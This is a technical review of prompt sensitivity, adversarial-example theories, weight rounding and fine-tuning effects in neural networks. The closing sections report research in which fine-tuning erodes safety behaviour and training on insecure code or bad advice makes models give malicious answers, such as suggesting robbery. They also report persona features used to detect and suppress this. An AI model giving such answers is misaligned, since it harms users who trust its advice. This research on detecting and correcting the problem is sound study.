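A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers called an embedding. The network's output varies continuously with these numbers, but someone typing a prompt cannot change them by arbitrarily small amounts, because the smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes a token. Researchers therefore study prompt sensitivity, which is how much a model's answers change when someone rewords or reformats a prompt without changing its meaning.

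*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) summarises an influential early study by Melanie Sclar and co-workers, in which small changes in formatting moved the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. Across 53 tasks, the gap between GPT-3.5's best and worst formats reached 56 points, but the median gap was 6.4, so the most quoted figures describe unusual cases.

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, made a broader comparison using models from 2024 and 2025. They altered questions from standard tests in four ways: word-level errors such as typos and missing spaces, padding with quotation marks or blank lines, extra context such as a persona, and paraphrases. Human and AI judges checked samples of the altered questions and found that 99.8% kept all the crucial information. The table gives the largest fall in accuracy for each type of change, in percentage points, averaged over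 six multiple-choice tests.

| Model | Word-level errors | Padding | Extra context | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 1.6 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5 | 9.3 | 0.8 | 4.8 | 5.7 |
| Qwen 32B | 7.5 | 5.4 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 14.8 | 0.0 |

GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its results might differ with more. Claude Opus 4.5 was more accurate overall when allowed to reason step by step, but the average damage from word-level errors fell only from 2.79 points to 2.38. The paraphrases may have been mild partly because another language model wrote them in the kind of standard prose that models handle well.

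Romanou and colleagues also found that a single type of change altered the ranking of six open-weight models in 63% of cases. They then divided the variation in each model's results into differences between questions and differences between versions of the same question. Differences between versions made up about half of the total for most open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are upper limits because each model answered each version only once, and some answers might have changed on a second try at the same version.

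Models look much less reliable in the worst case, when they must answer every wording of a problem correctly. Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) gave eight open-weight models about 20 rewordings of each problem in *The Wording Effect*. One problem asked for the total thickness of four books. Phi-4, a small Microsoft model, gave the right answer, 188 mm, when the question was polite or addressed to an artist. When a rewording split the question into several smaller ones, it replied that it did not have enough information. Phi-4 scored 93.4% on a set of school mathematics problems with their original wording. It solved 99.2% of the problems in at least one wording, but only 38.2% in every wording.

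The worst-case score of 38.2% is compatible with high accuracy on a typical wording. If a model answered each wording correctly 95% of the time and its errors were independent, it would get all of 20 wordings right only 36% of the time (0.95²⁰). As with pictures, someone who searches for a failure will find one far more often than someone who tries a single variation. Some of the failures may also come from faulty rewordings, since AI models checked the rewordings and Thakur and colleagues did not compare those checks with human judgement.

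Some formatting effects have little to do with what a model knows. *Format Sensitivity Index* (Mehta, 2026) collected 140,000 answers from four models, using five sets of formatting instructions. The average gap between the best and worst instructions ranged from 2.4 points for Qwen-2.5-72B to 76.3 for Phi-4. When asked for JSON, a strict data format, Phi-4 usually put extra formatting marks in front of it. The scoring program could read only 2.8% of these answers and marked the rest wrong. An engineer can prevent this failure by using software to enforce the format, but that would not help with the question about the books.

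Newer models are still sensitive to wording, at least in open-ended tasks. *AlienBench* (2026) scored the novelty of creatures that models invented for another planet. Across the original prompt and five rewordings, the average score of Claude Opus 5.5 ranged from 3.80 to 6.57 and that of GPT-6 Astra from 2.13 to 5.07. Opus scored higher than Astra with the original prompt but lower with two of the rewordings. One rewording was not strictly equivalent to the original, because it added that the creature had evolved on its planet.

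Careful paraphrases can have much smaller effects. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), a study of how models make decisions, tested four models on 262 rewritten prompts and found no statistically reliable shift in their behaviour. Two AI judges had removed any rewrite that seemed to change the question. In *Global Automation Atlas* (2026), a model labelled 1,000 work tasks as exposed to automation or not, and each of three rewordings of its instructions left between 84% and 89% of the labels unchanged. This level of agreement may be good enough for a statistical summary, but not for a decision about a single task.

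### What carries over to text

Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, applied the theory of small changes to a model's internal representations, the lists of numbers that it computes from a prompt. If h₀ and h₁ represent two prompts with the same meaning, and p is the probability of the correct next token, then approximately

|log p(h₁) − log p(h₀)| ≤ ‖∇ log p(h₀)‖ · ‖h₁ − h₀‖.

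The change in the output is at most the local slope times the distance between the representations. Liu and Chu calculated this bound for eleven models with up to four billion weights. Within each model family, models with a larger average bound scored higher on an existing measure of prompt sensitivity, though no family had more than three models. When they made the two representations identical at one layer, sensitivity fell.

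They also found that typos moved the representation furthest, followed by stray spaces and punctuation, and that paraphrases moved it least. Typos break familiar words into unfamiliar tokens, while a paraphrase leaves most tokens unchanged. Romanou and colleagues likewise found that word-level errors harmed every model more than paraphrases did. So how far an edit moves the representation seems to be a reasonable guide to how risky the edit is.

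The formula is accurate only when the representations are close, so it is not a guarantee. In one Llama model, the distance between the representations of two equivalent prompts grew from almost zero in the first layers to about 70 in the last. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier that moves the representations of same-class pictures closer together, but they rescaled the classifier's representations to length 1, which limits any distance to 2. The language model's representations cannot have been rescaled in the same way, so some of the growth in distance may just reflect larger numbers in the later layers' representations.

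Lipschitz constants apply less well to language models. Their attention layers combine information from different tokens by multiplying parts of the input together. The slope of such a product grows with the size of the input, just as the slope of x² grows with x. Brau and colleagues explain that a standard attention layer therefore has no finite Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs. One can still find a constant for a limited region, but a region that contains two wordings of the same question may be too large for the constant to be useful.

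Testing one model gives some warning of which rewordings will cause trouble for others. Thakur and colleagues found that the types of rewording that reduced the number of correct answers most were largely the same across their eight models. Finer predictions have been less successful. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) tested whether six features of the wording of prompts that ask models to grade answers predict how well different models' grades agree. Only the strictness of the instructions about output format seemed to work. Agreement rose by 0.076, on a scale where 1 is perfect, with each step towards stricter instructions, but the rise was only 0.005 in a family of prompts written to vary those instructions.

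## Why does training produce networks that are so easily fooled?

The theorems about random weights do not explain why training fails to remove the fragility. Ordinary training measures only a network's answers on the training examples, so nothing in it directly penalises steep slopes around them. But some of the many networks that fit the same examples are robust, so this alone does not explain why training produces a fragile one. Different researchers have blamed the data, the size of the networks, the shape of the region that a network assigns to each class, the way it stores features, and the training algorithm.

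### Useful but fragile features

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (2019), Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues attributed this vulnerability to the data. They argued that images contain patterns that people cannot see but that predict the correct label, and that a network trained only for accuracy will use them.

In their definition, a feature f is any function that turns an image x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. With two classes labelled y = 1 and y = −1, the feature is useful if y·f(x) is positive on average. It is robust if the average stays positive after an attacker changes each image, within some radius, to make y·f(x) as low as possible. A useful feature that fails this condition is a non-robust feature.

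Suppose that a classifier has two measurements of each image. The first averages 0.01 in one class and −0.01 in the other, with a standard deviation of 0.005. The second averages 0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the variation is bell-shaped and independent, the sign of the first measurement gives the right class 97.7% of the time and the sign of the second only 84%. The most accurate classifier weights each measurement by its average divided by its variance, which gives the score

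400x₁ + 2x₂.

A typical image of the first class scores 4 + 1 = 5. Lowering both measurements by 0.02 reduces the score by 8.04, almost all of it through x₁, and changes the predicted class. The classifier's heavy reliance on x₁ still fits the data, because x₁ is the better predictor of the class.

Adversarial perturbations can contain information that helps another network classify real images, so they don't only exploit the quirks of one network. Ilyas and colleagues showed this on CIFAR-10. They changed each training image slightly so that a standard network put it in a different class, then labelled it with that class. A picture of a dog might be labelled "cat" while still looking like a dog. A new network trained on these images classified 63.3% of normal test images correctly, compared with 95.3% for a network trained on the original data and 10% for guessing.

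In a harder version, they gave all the images of one class the same wrong label. Every dog, for example, was labeled "cat". A network that learned what dogs look like would call real dogs cats and do worse than guessing. The new network scored 43.7%, so it must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

The theory also explains why one altered image can fool several networks, since networks trained on similar data should learn similar fragile features. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on relabelled images made with a 50-layer network. The 50-layer network's adversarial examples most often fooled the designs that had learned most from these images.

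The experiment shows only that some adversarial examples use real patterns. Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that do not fool other networks, and a new network cannot learn to classify images by training on them. Ilyas and colleagues accept that other causes may exist. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls such examples "adversarial bugs", meaning weaknesses specific to one set of weights. Gabriel Goh found that traces of the robust features had leaked into the randomly relabelled images, though they accounted for only a small part of the accuracy. Leakage cannot explain the result of the harder version of the experiment, in which the visible features point to the wrong class.

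Researchers also disagree about what the fragile features are. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) objects that if these features were as useful as ordinary ones, a network should be able to learn good general-purpose representations from them alone. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many of them are small parts of things people recognise, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers, rather than meaningless artefacts of the dataset.

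Thesing, Antun and Hansen (2019), in *What do AI algorithms actually learn?*, proposed a similar idea, which they called "false structures". In their thought experiment, every training picture of a fire engine has a small blue line in the corner. A learner could get every answer right by looking for the line, but removing the line would then change its answer. They conjecture that networks learn the false structure because it is simpler than the true one, and say that mathematics alone cannot prove this. The evidence they cite is mostly the known failures that the conjecture is meant to explain.

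### Too few parameters to be smooth

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, argued that networks may simply be too small. Fitting n training examples takes roughly n parameters. If each example has d inputs, fitting them with a smooth function takes roughly nd. Their theorem covers any function with p parameters that fits the training labels more closely than the noise in those labels should allow. Leaving out logarithms and a factor that depends on the noise, its Lipschitz constant must be at least about

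√(nd/p).

MNIST has 60,000 training digits of 784 pixels each, so this gives 28 for a network with 60,000 parameters, 2.8 for one with 6 million, and 1 for one with about 47 million.

The proof resembles the generalisation bound for a list of N functions. In high dimensions, a smooth function has nearly the same value at almost every point, a property related to isoperimetry, so it is unlikely to match noisy labels that vary from one point to the next. For a function with Lipschitz constant L, the probability of fitting all n labels is at most about e^(−nd/L²), and the probability that any of N functions fits them is at most N times that. A model with p parameters behaves roughly like a list of e^p functions, so probably none of them fits unless L² is at least about nd/p.

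The theorem assumes noisy labels, weights that are not enormous, and inputs distributed like a bell-shaped cloud, a sphere, or a mixture of these. It mainly concerns squared error, but *Does Order Matter* (2026) cites later work that extends it to common classification losses.

Unlike the others, this explanation predicts a minimum network size. In 2018 Aleksander Madry and co-workers trained networks of various sizes to resist attacks on MNIST. Robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. Bubeck and Sellke replaced the number of pixels in their law with an "effective dimension" of 15 to 150, because real digits vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could. The law then requires 1 to 10 million parameters. This is closer to the experimental results than the old rule of one parameter per example, but most of the improvement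 came below the predicted minimum.

For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke estimated a minimum of 10 to 100 billion parameters, when the largest robustly trained networks had about a billion. They call these comparisons "highly speculative", and the minimum depends heavily on the effective dimension of the data. They also mention an estimate of 40 for ImageNet's effective dimension, which would put the minimum at about 560 million parameters, a size that researchers had already reached.

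The law may be weaker for other data. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) finds that for general distributions, a number of parameters proportional to n may be enough. The bound also doesn't apply if training stops before the network fits the noise. Most importantly, the law rules out smooth small networks but doesn't guarantee that large networks will be smooth.

### Too many dimensions

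In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) looked at all the images that a network confidently assigns to a class. They call this set the network's perceptual manifold, and define it for class c as

{x : p(c | x) > 0.9},

where x is any possible image and p(c | x) is the probability that the network gives to the class. The set for "cat" contains photographs of cats, but it may also contain patterns that no person would call a cat.

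To sample the set, they started with random noise and followed the gradient until the network's confidence passed 0.9. They then measured the samples' variance along each of their main directions, λ₁, λ₂ and so on, and calculated the participation ratio:

(λ₁ + λ₂ + …)²/(λ₁² + λ₂² + …).

If the samples vary equally in ten directions and not at all in the others, the ratio is 10. For a standard CIFAR-10 network that was 94.78% accurate on normal images but 0% under attack, the ratio was about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. For natural images of a single class, it was about 10, and another measure of dimension gave about 20. The same gap appeared in CLIP, a model that matches pictures to text. Its set for a string of random letters had over 135,000 dimensions out of a possible 150,528, about as many as its set for "a photo of a bedroom".

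Salvatore and colleagues suggest that a set with so many dimensions fills so much of the space of images that every picture lies close to it. They illustrate this with a d-dimensional ellipsoid placed at random in a space of D dimensions. Its average squared distance from a random point is approximately

(D − d)/6 + max(0, √(d/6) − R)²,

where R is the ellipsoid's typical radius. For D = 3,072, the first term falls from 509 at d = 20 to 2 at d = 3,060. In their example, the total falls from about 500 to about 50. Even 50 corresponds to a distance of about 7, four times the largest L2 change that the usual attack radius of 8/255 per pixel allows. The toy model therefore gives the direction of the effect but not its size.

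The theory predicts that more robust networks have sets that are lower-dimensional and further from a random image. Salvatore and colleagues confirmed both predictions on 18 CIFAR-10 networks with different levels of robustness. The most robust networks still had a participation ratio of about 250. A few of their classes had lower ratios, and some samples from those classes looked like horses, dogs or deer instead of noise.

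These correlations do not show that high dimension causes fragility, because nobody trained the networks to have low-dimensional sets. Developers had trained most of them to resist attacks, and that training could lower the dimension and improve robustness without one causing the other.

Another problem is that fragility could itself produce a high measured dimension, because the samples start as random noise. Noise varies about equally in all 3,072 directions. If a tiny change is enough to make a network confident, the samples remain almost pure noise and their participation ratio stays close to 3,072. Salvatore and colleagues got similar results when they repeated their distance measurements starting from real photographs, but this does not settle whether high dimension causes fragility or fragility causes the high measurement.

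### Overlapping features

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, looked for the cause inside the network instead. A representation with n numbers can hold only n features at right angles to each other. If most features are absent from most inputs, a network can store many more by letting them overlap, which is called superposition. The overlap normally does little harm because few features are active at once.

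Suppose a target feature overlaps with 50 others by 0.1 each, and the network ignores any signal below 0.3. An input with two of the other features at strength 1 adds only 0.2 to the target, too little to switch it on. An attacker who activates all 50 at strength 0.1 adds 0.5, which is enough. Many small changes add up here just as they do across pixels, but these changes are to the network's features.

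Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on toy networks that compress 100 features into 20 numbers and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled the amount of superposition by changing how rare the features were in the training data, because a network stores more features when they are rarer. They trained 30 networks, and those with more superposition were generally more vulnerable to attack, though vulnerability dipped where the networks stored features in opposite pairs.

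They then tested the reverse by training the toy networks on attacked inputs. The networks became more robust and stored fewer features per dimension. In one comparison, features in the ordinary network overlapped about twice as much as in the robust one. The robust networks often resisted attacks better than their amount of superposition would suggest, so the pattern of overlap may matter as well as the amount. The first experiment changed the data along with the superposition, but Gorton and Lewis argue that this should have hidden the effect rather than created it. The second experiment supports them because it compared networks trained on equally rare features.

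For real networks, the only evidence is that changing robustness changes superposition, and it is indirect. Gorton and Lewis studied versions of ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, that other researchers had trained to resist attacks of different strengths. They used sparse autoencoders, which try to rebuild a representation from a few active features at a time. The representations of more robust networks were easier to rebuild, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition. But a representation that varied in fewer directions would also be easier to rebuild, even if its features overlapped just as much. Gorton and Lewis also found that, in the last group of layers, images altered by a strong attack activated 2.8 times as many features as normal images, though a single-step attack barely increased the number.

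Nobody can yet change the superposition in a real network directly and see whether its robustness changes. Superposition also can't be the only cause, because the linear classifier that Goodfellow and colleagues fooled had no hidden features to overlap.

### A training algorithm that prefers fragile solutions

Some theorists have proved that training can end in a fragile network even when a robust one of the same design exists. Suppose the data form 100 tight clusters, 50 in each of two classes, whose centres are vectors of length 1, all at right angles to each other. One possible network adds up an input's overlap with each centre of the first class and subtracts its overlap with each centre of the second. An input at a first-class centre scores 1. An attacker can move it 0.01 away from every centre in its own class and 0.01 towards every centre in the other. Each of these 100 shifts lowers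 the score by 0.01, so together they bring it to zero, but the whole change has an L2 length of only 0.1.

A network with a separate neuron for each cluster can be much more robust. If each neuron doesn't respond to weak signals, the 0.01 shifts have almost no effect, and the attacker has to move the input a distance of about 0.71, which is about halfway to another cluster.

*Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks* (Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir, 2022) proved the first theorem of this kind. The theorem covers two-layer ReLU networks trained by gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Earlier work had shown that such training tends towards networks with a large margin relative to the size of their weights. The paper showed that a large margin of this kind can conflict with keeping examples far from the decision boundary in input space. A single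 small perturbation, added or subtracted according to the class, flips the network's answer on every training example. The theorem requires nearly perpendicular examples and, in its basic form, no more examples than input dimensions.

*The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to new examples and much larger training sets. When the data form k clusters whose centres have length √d, there is a network that withstands any change shorter than √d/8. Gradient flow leads to networks that classify new examples well, but a change of order √(d/k) can fool them. This holds however many neurons the network has.

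In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) proved that gradient descent moves each neuron's weights toward an average of the cluster centres. They also proved that if the labels name the cluster instead of just the class, the network learns the clusters separately and becomes about as robust as possible. Finer labels also improved robustness in their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

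A different activation function may also help. In *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, Min and Vidal (2024) raised each neuron's response to a power such as 3. Cubing reduces a response of 0.01 to one millionth. They proved that networks of this kind with one neuron per cluster are robust. Their claim that training finds such networks is partly conjecture, though their experiments support it.

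Even training that heads for a robust solution may take far too long to reach it. Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026), in *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, studied a two-neuron network trained on two points, −1 and 1. The most robust boundary is at 0, and gradient descent approaches it, but after t steps the remaining distance is almost always of order 1/ln(t). Halving the distance therefore requires squaring the number of steps, for example from a thousand to a million.

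All these theorems concern two-layer networks trained on very simple data. Photographs do not form perpendicular clusters, and nobody has proved that deep networks trained on them average their features in the same way.

### Which explanations fit together

The law of robustness is compatible with the theorems about gradient training. Enough parameters make a smooth solution possible, but ordinary training doesn't necessarily find it. This would explain why the larger networks in Madry's experiment, which were trained on attacked images, became robust.

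Fragile features, averaging and superposition may be partly the same phenomenon described at different levels. Li and colleagues conjecture that networks combine many robust local features into one fragile feature. Gorton and Lewis suggest that a network could learn to classify from the seemingly mislabelled images because the perturbations contained overlapping combinations of useful features. If so, the fragility comes from how the network combines useful information from the data.

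Varying only the width of a network would help to show whether superposition or averaging makes it easy to fool. Features can overlap less in a wider network, so if superposition is the main cause, wider networks should be more robust under ordinary training. The averaging theorems predict no such gain, and Vardi and colleagues found none when they varied the width of two-layer networks. Nobody has settled the question for deep networks, where a wider layer may store more features instead of reducing their overlap.

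Researchers could test whether excess dimension is a cause of fragility by training networks to have lower-dimensional perceptual manifolds without showing them any attacks. If the networks did not become more robust, high dimension would be only a symptom.

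## How can a small change to the weights break a model?

Derivatives also describe the effect of rounding a network's weights or training it further, but the first derivative is little help. Training ends near a minimum of the loss, where the slope is close to zero for every weight, so the damage depends on how quickly the slope grows as the weights move away from that minimum.

### Steep and shallow directions

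Suppose that training has ended at weights θ and someone adds a small change δ. To second order, the new loss is

L(θ + δ) ≈ L(θ) + ∇L(θ)·δ + ½ δᵀHδ.

At a minimum the gradient ∇L is zero, so a small change δ to the weights raises the loss by about ½ δᵀHδ. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that measure how fast the slope for each weight changes as each weight moves. For a change of length s in a direction with curvature λ, the rise equals ½λs². A change of length 0.1 raises the loss by ½ × 100 × 0.1² = 0.5 in a direction of curvature 100, but by only 0.00005 in a direction of curvature 0.01. If the network had given the correct answer a probability of 0.9, a rise of 0.5 would cut that to about 0.55.

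As with pixels, random changes to the weights do little harm, but changes in a few directions can do much more. The loss of a trained network usually curves steeply in a few directions and is almost flat in a great many others. If a network has a million weights, and the curvature is 100 in ten directions and 0.01 in all the others, the average curvature is about 0.011. A change of length 0.1 in a random direction then raises the loss by about 0.000055 on average, while the worst change of the same length raises it roughly 9,000 times as much.

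### Training for flat minima

The sharpness of a minimum is the largest rise in loss that any weight change of length ρ or less can cause. Foret, Kleiner and colleagues (2020), in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization for Efficiently Improving Generalization*, built a training method, SAM, that avoids sharp minima by solving

min over θ of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ρ of L(θ + δ) ].

The inner part is the loss after the worst allowed change to the weights, and training minimises this loss. With ρ = 0.05, a minimum with a loss of 0.01 and a greatest curvature of 100 has a worst-case loss of about 0.135. Another with a loss of 0.02 and a greatest curvature of 1 has a worst-case loss of about 0.021. SAM would therefore favour the second minimum, although ordinary training would favour the first.

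Finding the exact worst change at every step would take too long, so SAM estimates it. It computes the gradient on a batch of examples and moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest. It computes a second gradient there, returns to the original weights and uses the second gradient for the usual gradient descent step. Each step needs two rounds of backpropagation instead of one, so for a fair comparison Foret and colleagues let ordinary training pass through the data up to twice as many times. SAM still cut test error from 2.2% to 1.6% for one image classifier on CIFAR-10, and from 19.7% to 14.6% for another on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes.

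Many researchers had expected flat minima to bring these gains in accuracy on new data. But three years earlier, Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues had shown in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) that sharpness can change while the function stays the same. Multiplying the input of a ReLU neuron by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. Multiplying all the weights in one layer by 10 and dividing those in the next by 10 therefore doesn't change any of the network's answers.

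The smallest example is a network with one neuron and two weights, whose output for an input x is w₂·ReLU(w₁x). Suppose the correct output for x = 1 is 1 and the loss is half the squared error. The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) are both minima, and they define the same function. The greatest curvature at such a minimum is w₁² + w₂², which is 2 for the first pair and about 100 for the second. Dinh and colleagues proved that rescaling the weights in this way can make almost any minimum of a ReLU network arbitrarily sharp, so this measure of sharpness cannot by itself determine how well the network will do on new data.

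The second pair is more fragile to adding 0.1 to a weight, since raising w₂ from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the output. But a 10% change to either weight has the same effect in both pairs. Later measures, called adaptive sharpness, therefore limit the change to each weight in proportion to its size, which removes the effect of rescaling.

*A Modern Look at the Relationship between Sharpness and Generalization* (2023) tested several sharpness measures that rescaling does not change, both on image classifiers trained from scratch and on fine-tuned image and language models. In several cases, sharper minima did better on out-of-distribution data, contrary to the idea that flatter minima generalize better. Even these measures therefore predict performance on new data poorly. Sharpness predicts the effect of small weight changes much better, because that connection follows directly from the expansion.

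### Rounding the weights

Developers commonly store each weight of a language model in 16 bits. Quantization means rounding the weights so that each needs fewer bits, often 8 or 4. With N bits there are 2ᴺ possible values, and the simplest method spaces them evenly between the smallest and largest weight in a block. The gap between neighbouring values is

Δ = (largest − smallest)/(2ᴺ − 1),

and no weight moves by more than half of this.

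Suppose that all the weights in a block lie between −0.1 and 0.1. With 4 bits, the gap between representable values is 0.2/15, or about 0.013. If the block also contains one weight of 1.4, the gap grows to 1.5/15 = 0.1. Every other weight is then rounded to −0.1, 0 or 0.1, which destroys most of the information in those weights. Engineers limit this damage by using small blocks or by storing the outliers separately at full precision.

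The Hessian gives a rough estimate of how much rounding the weights will raise the loss. If the rounding errors are independent and evenly spread, their average square is Δ²/12, where Δ is the gap between adjacent rounded values, so the loss should rise by about Δ²/24 times the sum of the curvatures. Removing one bit roughly doubles Δ and so quadruples the estimated increase. The estimate holds only while the errors are small, and it assumes that they do not align with the directions of high curvature.

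### One weight among billions

Setting a single outlier weight to zero can break a model. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, did this to one of Llama-7B's roughly seven billion weights. The model wrote gibberish, and its average accuracy on seven tests fell from 70% to 35%. Its perplexity on Wikipedia text, roughly the number of equally likely tokens it is choosing between, rose from 5.67 to 1,211. Removing 7,000 other outliers instead, some of them larger, lowered the average accuracy by less than one point.

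The "super weight" sits in an early layer, where it multiplies an activation that is already large. Connections that skip over later layers then carry the result through the rest of the model. When Yu and colleagues removed the weight but put this result back, the model regained about 42% of its lost accuracy, so the weight must also act in other ways. They found no more than six such weights in any model. Running a single prompt and looking for spikes in the activations is enough to locate them. To compress a model, they reduced the outlier weights to a normal size, rounded all the weights, and then restored the super weight at full precision. This let them round weights in larger blocks with less damage to the model.

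Subramanian, Akinfaderin and Sehwag (2026), in *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training*, repeated the removal on five models at the published positions, and all five collapsed. In OLMo-1B, removing two weights raised perplexity from 13 to about 48,000. They also removed the two largest weights from five other models, with no measurable effect, which shows that size alone is a bad way to find the weights that matter. Those models may still have super weights, because Yu and colleagues identified theirs by spikes and noted that the super weight need not be the largest. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* describes a similar concentration in models that send each token through a few of many subnetworks, or "experts", where a very small number of the experts play a pivotal role.

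### Which models survive compression?

Most large models lose little accuracy when engineers round their weights to 4 bits with a good method. *Quantization Hurts Reasoning?* (2025) found that rounding to 4 bits was nearly lossless for models that reason step by step, while rounding to 3 bits often lowered their scores by three points or more. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), the largest fall in accuracy across five models and four tests was 3.1 points, though the paper also describes changes in how the models fail that accuracy does not measure.

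The damage from rounding a model's weights depends on the rounding method, the model's size and the task. *LogbQuant* (2026) found that evenly spaced 4-bit rounding reduced models almost to guessing, while logarithmic spacing, which puts more of the values near zero, held up better. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026) found that most of a 30-billion-weight Qwen3 model's losses on reasoning tasks at 4 bits were under four points, but a 4-billion-weight version lost much more on a hard mathematics test. Scores on general knowledge tests barely changed under the same rounding, so an engineer who checked only those tests would miss the damage.

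*Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026) covered 76 combinations of model, method and number of bits, and concluded that the number of bits alone does not determine how much a model degrades. The size of the rounding error does not determine it either. *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?* (2026) rounded trained models and models with random weights, and rounding preserved the individual weights about equally well in both. But the error grew far less from layer to layer in the trained models, because the new error in each block of layers tended to cancel part of the error coming in. Removing this cancellation sharply increased the final error.

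How a model was trained also seems to affect how well it tolerates rounding of its weights. *Training Dynamics Impact Post-Training Quantization Robustness* (2025) found that the standard practice of shrinking the step size towards the end of training made models more fragile under rounding. In a small language model, averaging the weights from successive points in training gave 3-bit versions that performed as well as or better than those trained the standard way.

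The most precise forecasts are about parts of a model. *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization* (2026) tried to predict which internal features of two small models would survive rounding to 6 bits, using only statistics from the unrounded model, such as each feature's peak strength. Given one feature that survived and one that did not, the forecast ranked the survivor higher 92% of the time in one model and 97% in the other. But the researchers fitted the forecast separately to each model, using features whose outcomes they already knew, so an engineer with a new model would still have to round it and test it.

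### Further training can undo safe behaviour

Fine-tuning moves the weights less evenly than rounding does, and it can weaken a model's refusals even when the new data are harmless. Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, applied the second-order formula to this problem. They replaced the Hessian with the Fisher information F, a related table that measures how fast the model's answers change with its weights, and computed F on safe answers. A weight change δ then reduces safe behaviour by about ½ δᵀFδ. They found that F has a few steep directions, and that a random change would lie almost entirely outside them.

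However, fine-tuning does not move the weights in a random direction, and its path bends. Even if the first steps avoid the steep directions, the bending can move the weights along them by a distance that grows with the square of the training time t. The damage grows with the square of that distance, and so at least as fast as t⁴. At that rate, doubling a short training run would multiply the damage by 16. The theorem assumes that the path bends towards the steep directions, so it explains how harmless training can do damage but does not prove that it will.

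Springer and colleagues then calculated a version of δᵀFδ for two small models fine-tuned on seven datasets. When they trained all the weights, bad medical and financial advice scored about as high as openly harmful data, and most of the harmless datasets scored lower. The score did not clearly separate the datasets when the researchers used LoRA, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains only a small correction. Calculating the score requires the actual change in the weights, so it can give a warning before safety tests but not before training.

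*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) found that harmless fine-tuning made the late layers sharper. This disrupted the step from recognising a harmful request to refusing it, but left the model's internal representation of the harm intact.

### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and co-workers fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding answers that contained security flaws. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, which they called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues reproduced the effect at OpenAI and found that training on bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, also caused it. They scored the models on 44 questions that might draw out bad behaviour. A model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank when asked for quick ways to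 make money. Models trained on correct advice showed no such change.

Wang and colleagues also mixed good and bad data. Misalignment appeared when 25% of the health advice was wrong, but only when 75% of the code was bad. About 120 examples of secure code were enough to bring the misaligned GPT-4o down to 0.1% misaligned answers. Edward Turner and co-workers showed that small models are vulnerable too, getting misaligned answers 40% of the time from a model with 14 billion weights, while 99% of its answers stayed coherent.

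To find the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder to compare GPT-4o's internal features before and after fine-tuning. One feature that grew stronger, which they called the "toxic persona", normally responds to the speech of morally dubious characters. Adding it to the original model's activations, the numbers its layers compute, produced misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activations suppressed such answers. The researchers suggest that a model learns many characters from its original training text, and that strengthening a malicious one makes the bad advice in the new data more likely, along with the character's other behavior. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open-weight models. Strengthening a single feature in an aligned model caused up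 to 62% of its answers to be misaligned.

The toxic persona feature could serve as an early warning. It grew noticeably when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. But the warning comes only after some training, and Wang and colleagues already knew which behaviour to look for.

### Forecasting the shift from the data

Persona vectors, which Runjin Chen and co-workers introduced in work from Anthropic in August 2025, offer a forecast before any fine-tuning. A researcher describes a trait in words, such as "evil", and collects the model's activations when instructions tell it to show the trait and when they tell it to do the opposite. As *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains, the vector is the difference between the two averages:

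v = average(h with the trait) − average(h without it),

where h is the list of activations at a chosen layer. To screen a dataset, one measures how far its answers lie along v compared with the answers the model would have given itself. If they lie much further along it, training on them should push the model towards the trait. The vector can also suppress the trait in a finished model, by subtraction.

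Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, dispute the persona explanation and instead predict bad answers from a prompt's similarity to the training data. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code or bad advice, in 12 combinations, and scored the answers to 822 ordinary user prompts for "evilness". They had first measured how far the original model's representation of each prompt lay from the average representation of the training prompts. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the worse the fine-tuned models' answers were. The average rank correlation between distance and evilness was −0.73, compared with −0.07 before fine-tuning.

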